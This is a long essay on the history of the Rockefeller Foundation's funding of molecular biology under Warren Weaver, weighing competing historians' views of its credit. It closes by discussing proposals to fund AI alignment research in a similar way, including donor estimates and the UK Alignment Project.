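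The historian Bruno Strasser, who has studied the first European institutes of molecular biology, argues that the field became a social reality only around 1960. Its ideas went back to the 1930s, but until about 1960 it had few institutions of its own and few people who thought of it as their profession. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* began in 1959. In 1962 the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology opened in Cambridge, and an institute of genetics that Delbrück had helped to plan opened in Cologne.

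The National Science Foundation's 1952 grant heading complicates this date a little, because American officials had a budget category for molecular biology years before Europe had the institutes. But the heading did not provide anyone with a career. Crick later joked that he started calling himself a molecular biologist because he was tired of telling inquiring clergymen that he was a mixture of crystallographer, biophysicist, biochemist and geneticist.

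Governments paid for most of the new institutes. According to Rheinberger, European officials noticed the field around 1960, worried about American dominance, and made molecular biology part of their national science plans. They built up research in their own countries first, and a joint European laboratory came later. The new institutes gave molecular biologists the permanent posts that the foundation had been unwilling to create for biophysicists in 1938.

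## How much credit the program deserves

Weaver wrote in his 1970 autobiography that the foundation's money had encouraged and accelerated molecular biology and even helped to start it, and that redirecting the money in 1932 was the most important thing he had ever been able to do. Others have since made stronger claims. The Rockefeller Foundation describes his work as "successful in launching the new field." The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, credits him with using grants to "cajole the best minds" into bringing physical techniques to biology. Someone recommending *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* on an online forum wrote that "one dude called Warren Weaver, basically created the field."

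Historians are less sure how much credit the program deserves, and they disagree with one another. This is partly because a funder can get credit for naming a field, equipping it, speeding it up or causing it, and evidence for one of these may be useless for another. Donors mostly want to know about the hardest kind of credit to establish, counterfactual credit, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funder.

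### What the spending totals count

Weaver wrote that the grants in his experimental biology program came to roughly $90 million between 1932 and his retirement in 1959. That figure is almost certainly too high. His retrospective for the foundation put his division's total spending through 1958 at $88.3 million, and about a third of that went to agriculture. Experimental biology received $48.9 million. He seems to have mistaken the whole division's total for the program's.

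Lily Kay estimated that the foundation spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States from 1932 to 1959. By her account, this was more than a quarter of its spending on the non-medical biological sciences, including agriculture, so she and Weaver probably had a similar overall total in mind. Her figure excludes European grants, including those to Svedberg, Astbury, Hevesy and Perutz. The narrowest figure, from Weaver's retrospective, is $14.4 million for work that combined biology with chemistry, physics or mathematics.

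Estimates of what it cost to build molecular biology therefore range from $14 million to $90 million. The low figure is closer to the program's original idea, but it is probably too low, because general support for biology departments also helped people who became molecular biologists. None of the totals includes what universities paid for salaries and laboratories.

### Fifteen laureates out of eighteen

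Weaver wanted something more objective than his own opinion and found a count by George Beadle. According to Rees, Beadle identified eighteen Nobel laureates from 1954 to 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology, fifteen of whom had received help from the foundation. Weaver thought the timing mattered more than the number, because the help had come on average more than nineteen years before the prize.

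Beadle was hardly neutral. Foundation money had supported him at nearly every stage of his career before he won the Nobel Prize himself in 1958, so he was presumably one of the fifteen funded winners. The bigger problem is that we can't work out what share of grantees won from the fact that fifteen of eighteen winners had received foundation money.

Suppose the foundation had funded a share q of all scientists about as promising as these eighteen, and its money made no difference to any of them. It would still have funded about 18q of the winners. If q was 0.8, this comes to 14.4, and the actual count was 15.

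| Share of comparable scientists funded (q) | Funded winners expected anyway (18q) | Excess in Beadle's count | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 11.4 | Far below one in a million |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 50% |

The chances in the last column are calculated as if the eighteen winners were independent of one another. They weren't quite, since François Jacob, André Lwoff and Jacques Monod shared both a prize and an institute, so the real chances are probably less extreme. Still, the count is impressive if q was 0.5 and means almost nothing if q was 0.8.

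The value of q was probably high. The division's $2 million a year was a large share of the research money available in the United States in 1932, and CSPO treats the foundation as the dominant private funder of biomedical research until the war. The foundation had even less competition in Europe. In *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, the historian Pnina Abir-Am (2010) writes that it enjoyed "solitary splendor" between the wars. It sponsored research in more than twenty European countries when many of their governments were bankrupt and the American government was keeping out of foreign affairs.

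If only project grants count as support, though, q was low, perhaps around one in eight early in the program. Weaver had chosen only 39 project grants by the end of 1934, while his officers visited 312 laboratories in the program's first three years. But Beadle evidently counted any assistance, which could include an early-career fellowship. The foundation gave far more people that kind of help, and it reached still more if general grants to departments are included. A fair test has to use the same definition of support for the winners and for everyone else, because a broad definition raises q as well as the number of winners counted.

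A more recent list could be much longer or much shorter under a different definition. In *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*, Michael Breidenbach counts 47 laureates who received significant support from the Rockefeller philanthropies before they won. He combines the foundation with the Rockefeller Institute, where several of the 47 were simply employees. His entry for Vincent du Vigneaud mentions only that he served on the Institute's board, although Weaver had given him project grants. Breidenbach also leaves out Linus Pauling and Beadle, two of the foundation's best-known grantees.

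### Picking winners and making them

Even a large excess over 18q would not prove that the money had helped, because the officers may have been good at choosing young scientists who would have won anyway. To claim credit for the discoveries, the foundation would need evidence that these scientists would have done less, or done it later, without the grants.

If the foundation had many competitors, q was probably low and the count is good evidence that Weaver's officers could spot talent, but many of the scientists they picked could have found money elsewhere. If the foundation had few competitors, q was probably high and the count is poor evidence of anything, but a scientist whom it turned down might have had nowhere else to go, so each grant could have made a large difference. Kohler's evidence that the foundation had little competition for nearly twenty years fits the second case better.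 That lack of competition is the best argument for the program's importance, but it is also a reason to ignore the count, the program's most famous statistic.

The effects of later grants fit this reasoning. In the late twentieth century, a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made at most a small difference to how much scientists near the funding cutoff published, probably in part because many who missed out found other money. In the collapsing Soviet Union, where there was hardly any other money, small individual grants more than doubled the recipients' publications and led some of them to stay in science. American universities in the 1930s were poor but functioning, so their scientists were somewhere between these cases, while refugees like Hans Krebs and Max Perutz were closer to the position of the Soviet scientists.

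Fellowships for young scientists may also do more than grants to established scientists. An NIH postdoctoral fellowship raised a scientist's chance of publishing five or more papers by 23 percent. If fellowships had a similar effect in the 1930s, the foundation's cheap fellowships could have done more per dollar than the project grants Weaver became known for.

### What the nineteen years can and cannot answer

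Judging by the nineteen-year average, most of Beadle's fifteen must have been young or little known when the foundation first funded them. The foundation only occasionally gave money to scientists who were already famous and later claimed them as its own.

A long lead is less impressive as evidence of foresight. Laureates often wait many years for their prizes, and those years have nothing to do with how early a funder recognized them. Five laureates from the period have reasonably clear dates:

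| Laureate | First foundation support | Important result | Prize | Years from support to result | Years from result to prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo Theorell | 1933 | First purified oxidation enzyme, 1934 | 1955 | 1 | 21 |
| George Beadle | 1931 | Genes and chemical reactions, 1941 | 1958 | 10 | 17 |
| Max Perutz | 1939 | Shape of hemoglobin, 1960 | 1962 | 21 | 2 |
| Dorothy Hodgkin | 1940 | Structure of penicillin, 1945 | 1964 | 5 | 19 |
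| Jacques Monod | 1936 | Control of genes, 1961 | 1965 | 25 | 4 |

On average, 25 years passed between the first support and the prize, but half of that time came after the result. These five may not be typical of Beadle's fifteen, and choosing a different result would change some of the numbers. Hodgkin's prize, for example, also recognized her work on vitamin B12, about a decade after penicillin. Still, the wait for the prize was long enough that nineteen years is not a good measure of how far ahead Weaver's officers could see.

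The early dates also follow partly from the kind of grant. Fellowships go to young scientists, so any large fellowship program will have funded many future laureates long before their prizes. The connection between the money and the discovery also weakens as the gap grows. When Monod visited Caltech in 1936, his work on the control of genes was 25 years away, and a war, several other funders and much new genetics came in between. The foundation kept supporting him, and according to Breidenbach it gave his department at the Pasteur Institute $50,000 in 1954. That grant probably deserves more credit for the result than the trip to California.

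### The successes Weaver named in 1936

Beadle chose his eighteen names after he knew who had won. Weaver had made a different sort of list in May 1936, when the program was about three years old. It covered "deeper influences," meaning changes of direction that would not have happened without the program. He admitted that the program's success was still more potential than actual. Kohler reports that Weaver gave seven examples: Linus Pauling, Thorfin Hogness, Dorothy Wrinch, Robert Robinson, William Astbury, John Runnström, and the Copenhagen group of Niels Bohr, August Krogh and George de Hevesy.

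Two of the seven did about as well as Weaver could have hoped. Pauling moved from studying minerals to hemoglobin, and then to the alpha-helix and sickle-cell anemia. Radioactive tracers became an ordinary tool of biology, and Hevesy won the 1943 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on them. By Breidenbach's figures, the foundation had spent more than $58,400 on his equipment, materials and assistants in the 1930s.

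Astbury's contribution is harder to judge, because he was usually early but seldom right about the details. He helped persuade biologists that X-rays could reveal the structure of large molecules, and his laboratory took early pictures of DNA. But he got keratin's fold wrong, and in 1951 he failed to follow up his assistant Elwyn Beighton's photograph of DNA, which was much like the one that later helped Watson and Crick.

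Robinson, an organic chemist at Oxford, was an excellent scientist to support, but he is a doubtful example of the program changing a scientist's direction. He was already one of the world's leading organic chemists in 1936, and he won his 1947 Nobel Prize for work on plant substances, the kind of chemistry he had been doing all along. When chemists argued during the war about the structure of penicillin, he backed the wrong one, and Hodgkin settled the matter with X-rays.

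Hogness, at Chicago, is a much better example. As a physical chemist he had studied how iodine gas becomes electrically charged and how the simple gas cyanogen forms chains. By 1940 his group was isolating enzymes that cells use to handle oxygen. This was a real change of subject and it produced solid biochemistry, but few people outside the field would recognize his name. Wrinch's theory of protein structure was wrong. Runnström built a respected school in Stockholm that studied the chemistry of developing sea urchin eggs, but the chemical explanation of development that many expected in the 1930s did not arrive for decades.

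Two clear successes, one clear failure and four useful programs of research are a good record for such an early list. The sample is small, and Weaver was writing a progress report for the people who controlled his budget. But he could not know how the work would turn out, so the list is better evidence of his judgment than Beadle's count.

The two lists hardly overlap. Of the nine scientists Weaver named in 1936, only Pauling won a prize between 1954 and 1965. Bohr and Krogh had won theirs before the program began. Weaver listed no geneticists, although the foundation was already supporting Beadle and Boris Ephrussi, and he named no one for work on nucleic acids. The program funded many of the scientists who later made it famous, but they were not the ones Weaver was proudest of. This suggests that the foundation did well partly because it backed many able people across several fields, and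 less because Weaver foresaw which research would lead to the gene.

### Kohler's case for a new kind of patron

Kohler gives the program substantial credit, but not for its central idea, which he considers commonplace. He considers Weaver's new role as a manager of science a larger achievement than the choice of biology, and he thinks this role depended as much on the foundation as on Weaver. Fosdick protected the program from trustees whose wishes changed with the economy, and the foundation covered so many subjects that nobody could hold Weaver to one practical goal.

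Kohler also finds that the program had a real effect on science, mostly in biochemistry. A new generation of biochemists appeared in the late 1930s, many of them from the program. They could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and combined organic chemistry with a feeling for how living bodies work. Kohler thinks Weaver could redirect the discipline because he saw it more broadly than the scientists he supported.

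This is probably the best-supported claim for the program's effect on a whole field, because each step can be traced. The foundation paid for particular machines and isotopes, identifiable people learned to use them, and those people published work that required them. Rudolf Schoenheimer's experiments at Columbia are the clearest case. It is less clear how much of the change would have happened anyway. Harold Urey had discovered deuterium independently of the program, émigrés brought European chemistry to America whether or not the foundation paid their salaries, and the Rockefeller Institute was building the same instruments. Kohler also worked mainly from the foundation's own files, which are a better record of how officers made decisions than of how those decisions affected laboratory work.

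The role may also have influenced later funders. Physics Today's *A postwar guide to winning a science grant* describes how officers, advisers and grantees of the private foundations built an "influential template" for how major funders chose grants after the war. Kohler sees a similar connection in Vannevar Bush's plan for what became the National Science Foundation. If both are right, Weaver's way of giving money may have outlasted his choice of subjects, although government agencies replaced his personal judgment with peer review.

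Kohler complains at the end of his 1976 article that public funding of science has tended to be either narrowly practical or without "a keen and discriminating vision." The discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s don't support this very well. The publicly funded Medical Research Council paid for the Cambridge group through years of slow work on proteins, and an NIH scientist deciphered the first word of the genetic code. Kohler himself names Walter Fletcher of the Medical Research Council as a manager of science like Weaver, so a public body could evidently have such a manager too.

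### Abir-Am's attack and the replies

The sharpest challenge to the program's reputation came in 1982, when Abir-Am published a long article on it in *Social Studies of Science*. Vivette García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011) describes her argument and the dispute that followed. At the time, many historians accepted that the foundation's policies of the 1930s had been central to the rise of molecular biology. Abir-Am argued that the foundation could have been one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960 without having been central. In her view, its contribution to the new discipline was more apparent than real.

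She argued that the policy amounted to technology transfer. The foundation selected scientists who were also good administrators and paid them to apply the tools of physics to biological problems, which she called the "colonization" of biology by physics. The foundation wanted quick scientific progress, and new instruments could reliably provide it. But a new discipline needed a different relationship between physical and biological knowledge, and in her account physicists kept the upper hand in the partnerships the foundation funded.

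The first half of this argument is strong, and Weaver would have accepted some of it. Most of his project grants paid for a physical technique, and many biologists who used the machines remained physiologists or biochemists. Molecular biology also needed an idea about how genes carry information, which buying instruments could not provide.

The claim that physicists dominated biologists is weaker, because the physical scientists needed biologists' help to work well. At Utrecht, where the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver shared a project, the biologists were at first lost in Ornstein's laboratory, and the physicists were equally lost in biology. In 1935 Kluyver told one of Weaver's officers that they now got on very well and that Ornstein's constant checking of his light sources had taught him a good deal about accuracy. The foundation supported the group until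 1957. Work at Chicago slowed whenever the physical chemists had no active biological partner, and a joint project between Harvard and MIT suffered for the same reason.

Four historians published replies in 1984. John Fuerst argued that physics had supplied more than techniques, because it had also helped define which problems molecular biologists would study. Edward Yoxen likewise doubted that technology transfer was central. He had argued earlier that the foundation organized research around chosen problems to change what counted as an explanation in biology. If biologists had to describe a problem in terms of molecules, only a molecular answer would count as an explanation. Robert Olby pointed in reply to Weaver's support of Astbury and Pauling, and Ditta Bartels discussed whether the funding policy had succeeded or failed.

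Pauling's work doesn't fit Abir-Am's argument well. He did bring physical methods to proteins, but his model of how hemoglobin takes up oxygen explained the molecule's function by its structure, and that kind of explanation became one of the field's main ideas. Astbury's case is more mixed, because his X-ray pictures remained useful longer than his theories did.

In her answer, Abir-Am accused Fuerst and Yoxen of confusing the foundation's philosophy with what it did. Weaver and his colleagues believed that physics and chemistry would eventually explain life, which she considered a slightly old-fashioned form of positivism. But she denied that such a belief turns directly into a policy for awarding grants. She thought it was equally wrong to explain the rise of a science by funding policy alone or by ideas separated from money and politics. This seems right, because it would be hard to predict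 Weaver's grants for seed collections and fruit-fly stocks from his speeches about a science of man, even though both came from the same office.

Abir-Am's 2002 position was easier to reconcile with those of her critics. As García Deister summarizes it, the foundation accelerated the "molecularization" of the life sciences, the spread of explanations and methods based on molecules, but did not directly help to build molecular biology as a discipline with its own identity. The founding of the first European institutes around 1960 fits this view. Bruno Strasser's *Institutionalizing molecular biology in post-war europe* connects them with postwar economic reconstruction and with scientists who knew how to present their field to national science planners, and Weaver had very little to do with either.

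Much of the dispute therefore depends on what people mean by molecular biology. If they mean a profession with institutes, journals and jobs, then governments and postwar scientists built most of it, and the foundation had declined to create posts even for biophysicists. But the foundation had paid for a good part of it if they mean a way of studying life that a few dozen people were already practicing in 1940. In her 2010 article, Abir-Am herself attributes the foundation's interwar impact to its "careful selection of promising individuals and institutions" and its choice of targeted fields. She is much more critical of its later years, when she thinks it failed to adapt after the war, followed others with a "me too" agenda in the 1950s, and finally dropped out. Others look at the same events and praise Weaver for leaving the field at the right moment.

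### Kay and the charge of social control

Lily Kay, unlike Abir-Am, thought the foundation had been extremely influential, and its influence worried her. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), a history centered on Caltech, she argued that molecular biology grew out of systematic efforts by leading scientists and their sponsors to steer research toward "a shared vision of science and society." For the sponsors, that vision included the hope of controlling human behavior, which Weaver and Mason had expressed openly in 1933. Kay thought the foundation preferred to study life in terms of molecules because people can take molecules apart, understand them and eventually manage them.

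Kay's accusation and the admirers' praise both depend on the foundation having shaped the field, since it deserves neither blame nor credit for a direction it did not influence. If Abir-Am is right that the foundation contributed little to the discipline, then both Kay's accusation and Weaver's boast are weaker.

Kay's best evidence concerns the choice of subjects. The foundation and its favorite laboratories put proteins first, because Weaver thought that proteins took part in almost every process of life. In 1945 Pauling and Beadle asked the foundation to support a fifteen-year, $6 million plan to solve the central problems of biology, and proteins had a leading place in it. Money on this scale can change what a university works on. The focus on proteins may also have kept researchers from working on nucleic acids, although most biochemists of the 1930s would have chosen proteins without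 the foundation's encouragement.

The program's social aims help explain why the trustees approved a biology program during the Depression, but they explain little about what scientists found with the money. Weaver talked to his trustees about breeding superior men, while Delbrück counted holes in layers of bacteria and Perutz spent more than twenty years on one protein. Neither man's results depended on a theory of social control, and the structure of DNA would be the same whatever the funders had hoped for.

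Kay is more convincing if her claim is that the field did not grow at random. Officers with a definite view of science chose whom to support, and other kinds of biology received less, as Simon Flexner had predicted in 1934. But any plan leaves some things out. To show that this one did harm, Kay would need to identify a neglected line of biology that would have done better with the money. Avery's work on DNA is the obvious candidate, but the Rockefeller Institute supported him, so he did not need Weaver's money.

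### A problem that nobody had set in advance

García Deister breaks the standard account into three claims: the foundation was instrumental in the rise of molecular biology, it achieved this by funding research on the fundamental problems of life, and the control of genes was one of those problems. Abir-Am had attacked only the first claim, and García Deister attacks the other two by examining how Jacob and Monod discovered the operon.

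The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is present. In 1961 Jacob and Monod explained how. One gene produces a repressor, which attaches to a control site called the operator and stops the cell from using the genes next to that site. When lactose appears, it disables the repressor, and the cell starts to make the enzymes. The operator and the genes it controls form an operon. Jacob and Monod were not yet certain in 1961 whether the operator was part of the DNA, but by 1963 they had concluded that it was.

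García Deister points out that nobody at the Pasteur Institute in Paris had set out to solve the problem of gene regulation, though textbooks present the operon as the solution to that fundamental problem. In the early 1950s Monod was studying how bacteria adjust their enzymes to their food, and Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria. After 1954 they worked on different floors, with different bacteria, and traded ideas in the corridors. Gene regulation became a definite problem that they could attack together only after they realized that their results might have the same explanation. Gene regulation had not been among the great problems in Pauling's plan of 1945.

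García Deister concludes that the foundation's money had its effect by spreading techniques rather than by solving problems that officers and their advisers had chosen in advance. The foundation supplied apparatus to the Pasteur Institute, especially in the mid-1950s. People, methods and bacterial strains moved between Paris, Caltech, Harvard and Cold Spring Harbor. She also cites Kohler's later book, *Partners in Science* (1991), in which he found that Weaver cared less about particular problems than about people who worked across disciplines.

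This is a good argument against the view that Weaver listed biology's big questions and paid to have them answered. The money may still have mattered in Paris. Monod and Lwoff had both held foundation fellowships in the 1930s, and a funder can back able people without knowing what they will discover. The operon is also only one case. Biologists had been asking for decades what genes are made of and how they copy themselves before they could answer, and Muller had put those questions to physicists and chemists in 1936. The foundation could reasonably have planned around those questions, but it mostly paid for research on proteins instead.

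### Naming, equipping, speeding up and causing

The foundation named the field, and the Rockefeller Archive Center says scientists soon picked up the name. But according to Kohler, most of Weaver's projects in molecular biology were in biochemistry, while many of the people who later made the name famous were studying genes. The foundation deserves only a little credit for the name, since naming a field takes little effort.

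The evidence that the foundation equipped the field is much stronger. Many laboratories got ultracentrifuges, isotopes, X-ray apparatus and spectroscopes earlier because the foundation paid for them, and its fellows learned to use them. Even Abir-Am accepts this, although she thinks admirers make too much of it. But other people invented nearly all the instruments, other institutions were also building some of them, and several decisive experiments needed little more than glass dishes and a kitchen blender.

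The foundation almost certainly sped the field up, though nobody can measure by how much. The individual cases are better evidence than the Nobel count. Delbrück and Perutz both had poor alternatives, and a grant makes the most difference to people in that position. Delbrück's career bears out his grateful letter to Weaver, and Perutz's family could no longer support him. According to Rheinberger, many historians think the foundation played a vital role in "setting the stage," and these cases support that claim but little more.

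The evidence does not support the claim that the foundation caused molecular biology. Avery's work on DNA did not depend on Weaver's program, public money paid for most of the work on the double helix, and Bohr and Schrödinger drew physicists toward biology with ideas that the foundation had not commissioned. Any of these might have gone more slowly without the foundation's grants, but none seems to be something that only the foundation could have started.

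Government money for research began to grow quickly after 1945, which roughly limits how much time the foundation could have saved. Without the foundation, the research that depended on it most might have had no patron until then, and some of the researchers would have moved into other work or never got out of Europe. A delay of several years in phage genetics, protein structure and tracer biochemistry is plausible, and ten years is possible for some of that work. The structure of DNA would probably have been found later than 1953. But Wilkins, Franklin and Pauling were all working on it when Watson and Crick finished, and someone would almost certainly have found it by 1970.

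## Proposals to fund AI alignment as Weaver funded biology

Donors and their advisers have mostly heard the stronger version of this history, in which Weaver created a field almost alone. The Philanthropy Roundtable, for example, credits the foundation with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly." In 2026 that version reached a new audience. The artificial intelligence (AI) companies OpenAI and Anthropic have become so valuable that the people and charities who own shares in them expect to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of these donors want to fund AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend.

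### How the case reached AI donors

Open Philanthropy, a large San Francisco grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was studying historical models a decade ago. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, cited the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research as a risky investment whose success could justify many failures. The following year Luke Muehlhauser wrote Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which examined field-building, the deliberate use of money to create or enlarge a field. He chose cases partly for their resemblance to research on the risks of advanced AI, then a very small subject. He skimmed the case studies in the Philanthropy Roundtable's almanac for candidates, but molecular biology is not among the eight fields he wrote up.

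Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. He estimated that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thought they probably played a major part in moving authority over medical ethics from doctors to bioethicists. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, workshops and professorships, often work.

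Muehlhauser also studied two fields that had grown slowly, cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Their advocates had appealed to the public before doing much technical work and had disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who then turned against them. He warned that he had researched these cases quickly. Unlike these advocates, Weaver looked for allies in the neighboring sciences and paid them to work on his problems without leaving their departments.

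The newsletter FreakTakes was the main source of the argument for copying Weaver in particular. Its first long piece on him, *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, traced the division's budget before and after he arrived and described the early laboratories. It also answered two objections a skeptical donor might raise. It cited the long gap between the foundation's support and the Nobel Prizes as evidence that Weaver had not simply funded scientists who were already successful, and his later work on crops as evidence that he had not simply been lucky. Its conclusion described him as committed to "creating high-value branches at the expense of all other things." He was willing to leave even a successful field once it no longer needed him.

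In the spring of 2026 FreakTakes used this history to advise the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had announced a $20,000 essay contest in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, hoping it would help him find a research collaborator. One of the questions was how the foundation should spend possibly hundreds of billions of dollars to "make AI go well." FreakTakes submitted an essay on Weaver and then published an expanded version as *Turning risk appetite into impact*. Jassi Pannu answered the same question with an essay on how she would run the foundation, which Patel put first among the winners.

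### The argument for a single manager

FreakTakes summarizes Weaver's method as "true specialization in an extremely young field." A foundation would choose a manager, let them put most of a large budget into one field, and tolerate years with few results. It could back several managers at once, each with a different field.

FreakTakes argues that turning money into results is a problem of "organized complexity," a phrase Weaver made famous, and that donors therefore learn more from the record of successful funders than from first principles. It advises them to pick heroes and study them. This is reasonable advice, but a donor who studies only successful funders cannot tell how many others specialized just as boldly and failed.

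FreakTakes also assumes that grants in the same young field make one another more valuable, so a donor loses some of that value by spreading money widely. As evidence, it says that Weaver spent about 80 percent of his budget on molecular biology for two decades and did "next to no diversification." But the 80 percent figure is accurate only for experimental biology as a whole, and his early project grants ranged from hormones to fruit-fly genetics. Weaver concentrated on a large area of science and diversified within it. His record supports giving a manager a broad field more than it supports betting on one narrow idea.

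FreakTakes argues that few philanthropies work this way because "courage and trust are in short supply." The field had no name when Weaver chose it, he was not a member of the Rockefeller family, and he had few early results. Most people who tried the same thing today would lose their nerve or their job. The history supports this argument fairly well, since Fosdick kept the program going in 1934 when there was little to judge it by. But the appraisal and spending limits of that year show that the trustees did not simply leave Weaver alone.

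Finally, FreakTakes argues that donors should look for areas where other funders invest too little. Review panels at the NIH tend to favor accepted work in existing fields, and venture capitalists want a profit within about ten years, so neither is likely to fund a new science. According to FreakTakes, AI donors have enough money to fund several Weavers but not enough to find one by spreading their grants around. FreakTakes softened this claim in a footnote after reading how much money might be coming. The claim was written with about $5 billion a year in mind, but the footnote says that even $1 billion might be enough to diversify in cheaper subjects, such as computational law or experimental history.

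The essay's main examples come from new sciences, scientific instruments and what it calls "doing-heavy" discovery. One is better tools for biology, since a superhuman AI would still need good measurements to reason from. Another is a set of test sites for construction methods, like the test fields that agricultural researchers use for crops. A third is a model company at a business school, an idea that Polaroid co-founder Edwin Land once suggested to MIT. The essay never mentions alignment. The FreakTakes essay is about what people could achieve in partnership with a very capable AI, and it assumes that the AI will cooperate.

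### How much money is coming

The estimate that FreakTakes relied on has become the standard one. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), by the head of the payments company Stripe's climate program, adds up three pools of money. The first is the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent share of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion when the company was valued at $850 billion. The second is about $90 billion from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who owned roughly 13 percent of their company and had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, at a company valuation of $900 billion. Ransohoff allowed another $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, who have put shares into charitable accounts under a generous matching program.

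The total is about $370 billion. If the donors spent 10 percent a year, they would give away $37 billion a year. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15 percent, they would give about $110 billion a year, which Ransohoff rounds to $100 billion. Her best-known figure, $50 billion a year, is an illustration from the lower half of this range. It is about six times the Gates Foundation's budget. Americans already give about $600 billion a year to charity, so she thinks the system could absorb the money. But she doubts that there are $50 billion worth of projects these donors would want to fund.

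These sums depend heavily on two share prices. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the charitable funding platform Manifund quoted an earlier estimate by Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta, who put the Anthropic founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. That was less than half of Ransohoff's figure. The founders' stakes and pledges were about the same in both calculations, but Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled in between.

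Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed the estimate with the political theorist Rob Reich in July 2026, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger thought the numbers were reasonable as orders of magnitude, but said the range of outcomes was much wider than $40 billion a year might suggest. He expected historically large increases in giving for AI safety in particular. But his agreement adds little independent support. TNW, a technology news site, called his number "essentially Ransohoff's model restated by its largest expected beneficiary."

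Reich thought the estimate might be far too high, because rich people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 percent of their wealth a year, even during earlier waves of new wealth. At 1.5 percent, $370 billion would produce about $5.6 billion a year, close to what FreakTakes had first imagined. Reich was especially worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich also thought the estimate could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the economy within a decade or two have a strong reason to spend before it does.

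So far the OpenAI Foundation has promised much less than 10 percent. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reported in March that the foundation would grant the $1 billion over the next year, which is less than half a percent of the stake Ransohoff valued at $220 billion.

Even $1 billion is a lot compared with what Weaver had. His division's budget of about $2 million a year in 1932 would be roughly $50 million at today's prices. Measured as a share of the American economy, which has grown much faster than prices, it would be about $1 billion. FreakTakes is therefore right that AI donors could give several people budgets like Weaver's, but it would be harder to give them his position as one of the few people paying for university research.

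### From new sciences to alignment

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that donors should fund alignment because Weaver's method worked for biology. Several people have made parts of that argument, usually without mentioning Weaver.

One argument for philanthropic funding is that other funders leave some work undone. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that AI companies already invest heavily in making their own models safe, but that there is still a need for independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check how companies deploy them, and "continued advances in alignment science" that benefit the whole field. Weaver reasoned similarly when he left most nutrition research to government agencies and drug companies.

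The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also wants to bring outsiders into alignment research. It leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for such research. In the grant notice, *The Alignment Project* (2025), AISI invited applications from researchers in many fields who "may have never considered this topic before," and expected contributions from subjects as different as cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. Marcelo Mattar, a cognitive scientist at New York University, supported the project in a statement published by AISI, arguing that his field offers essential insights into human intelligence. People who recruit physicists into AI safety make a case even closer to Weaver's. They think alignment has plenty of experiments and too little theory, and that physicists are good at building mathematical theories that experiments can test.

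A third part comes from people who think alignment researchers work on the wrong problems. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a self-described postmortem, describes an earlier hope that alignment would stop being pre-paradigmatic, Kuhn's term for immature sciences, and start to progress faster. The essay now considers that hope "basically dead." It compares most researchers to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. If this is right, a donor who funds the best proposals from existing researchers will get more work on the easy problems. A manager who starts from the hard problems and looks for people to work on them might do better.

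Evan Miyazono, who runs a nonprofit, proposes a similar job. In the essay that won first place in Manifund's contest on managing the new money, he argues that institutions see every problem as one they already know how to solve. Venture capitalists look for startups, policymakers look for laws, and researchers look for research projects. A problem that needs several of these at once may get nobody's full attention. Miyazono wants a "field strategist" to find such gaps. He thinks planning a solution and carrying it out are largely separate skills, so different people can do them. This idea is controversial in a region where investors like to back founders. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* predicts that the role will matter more as money grows faster than the opportunities to use it.

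Weaver's career supports Miyazono on that point, since Weaver planned a program in sciences he had never practiced. But FreakTakes uses nearly the same term, "field strategists," for Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who did phage research themselves and recruited young scientists to it one at a time. Weaver could choose an area and keep people employed in it, while Delbrück and Luria knew which experiment a newcomer should try next. Someone funding alignment as Weaver funded biology would probably need people like them too.

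### What alignment funders do now

The Alignment Project is the clearest current attempt to bring outsiders into AI alignment research. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. More partners joined later, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. Other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, government agencies and philanthropies.

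AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The original timetable allowed one week to sort them, so reviewers could hardly have known most applicants as well as Weaver's officers knew the people they visited. AISI judged each short proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and invited 101 applicants to continue. Under the published plan, each then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor," which gave AISI a chance to shape the work before approving it, as Weaver often did. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded, about 7 percent of the applications.

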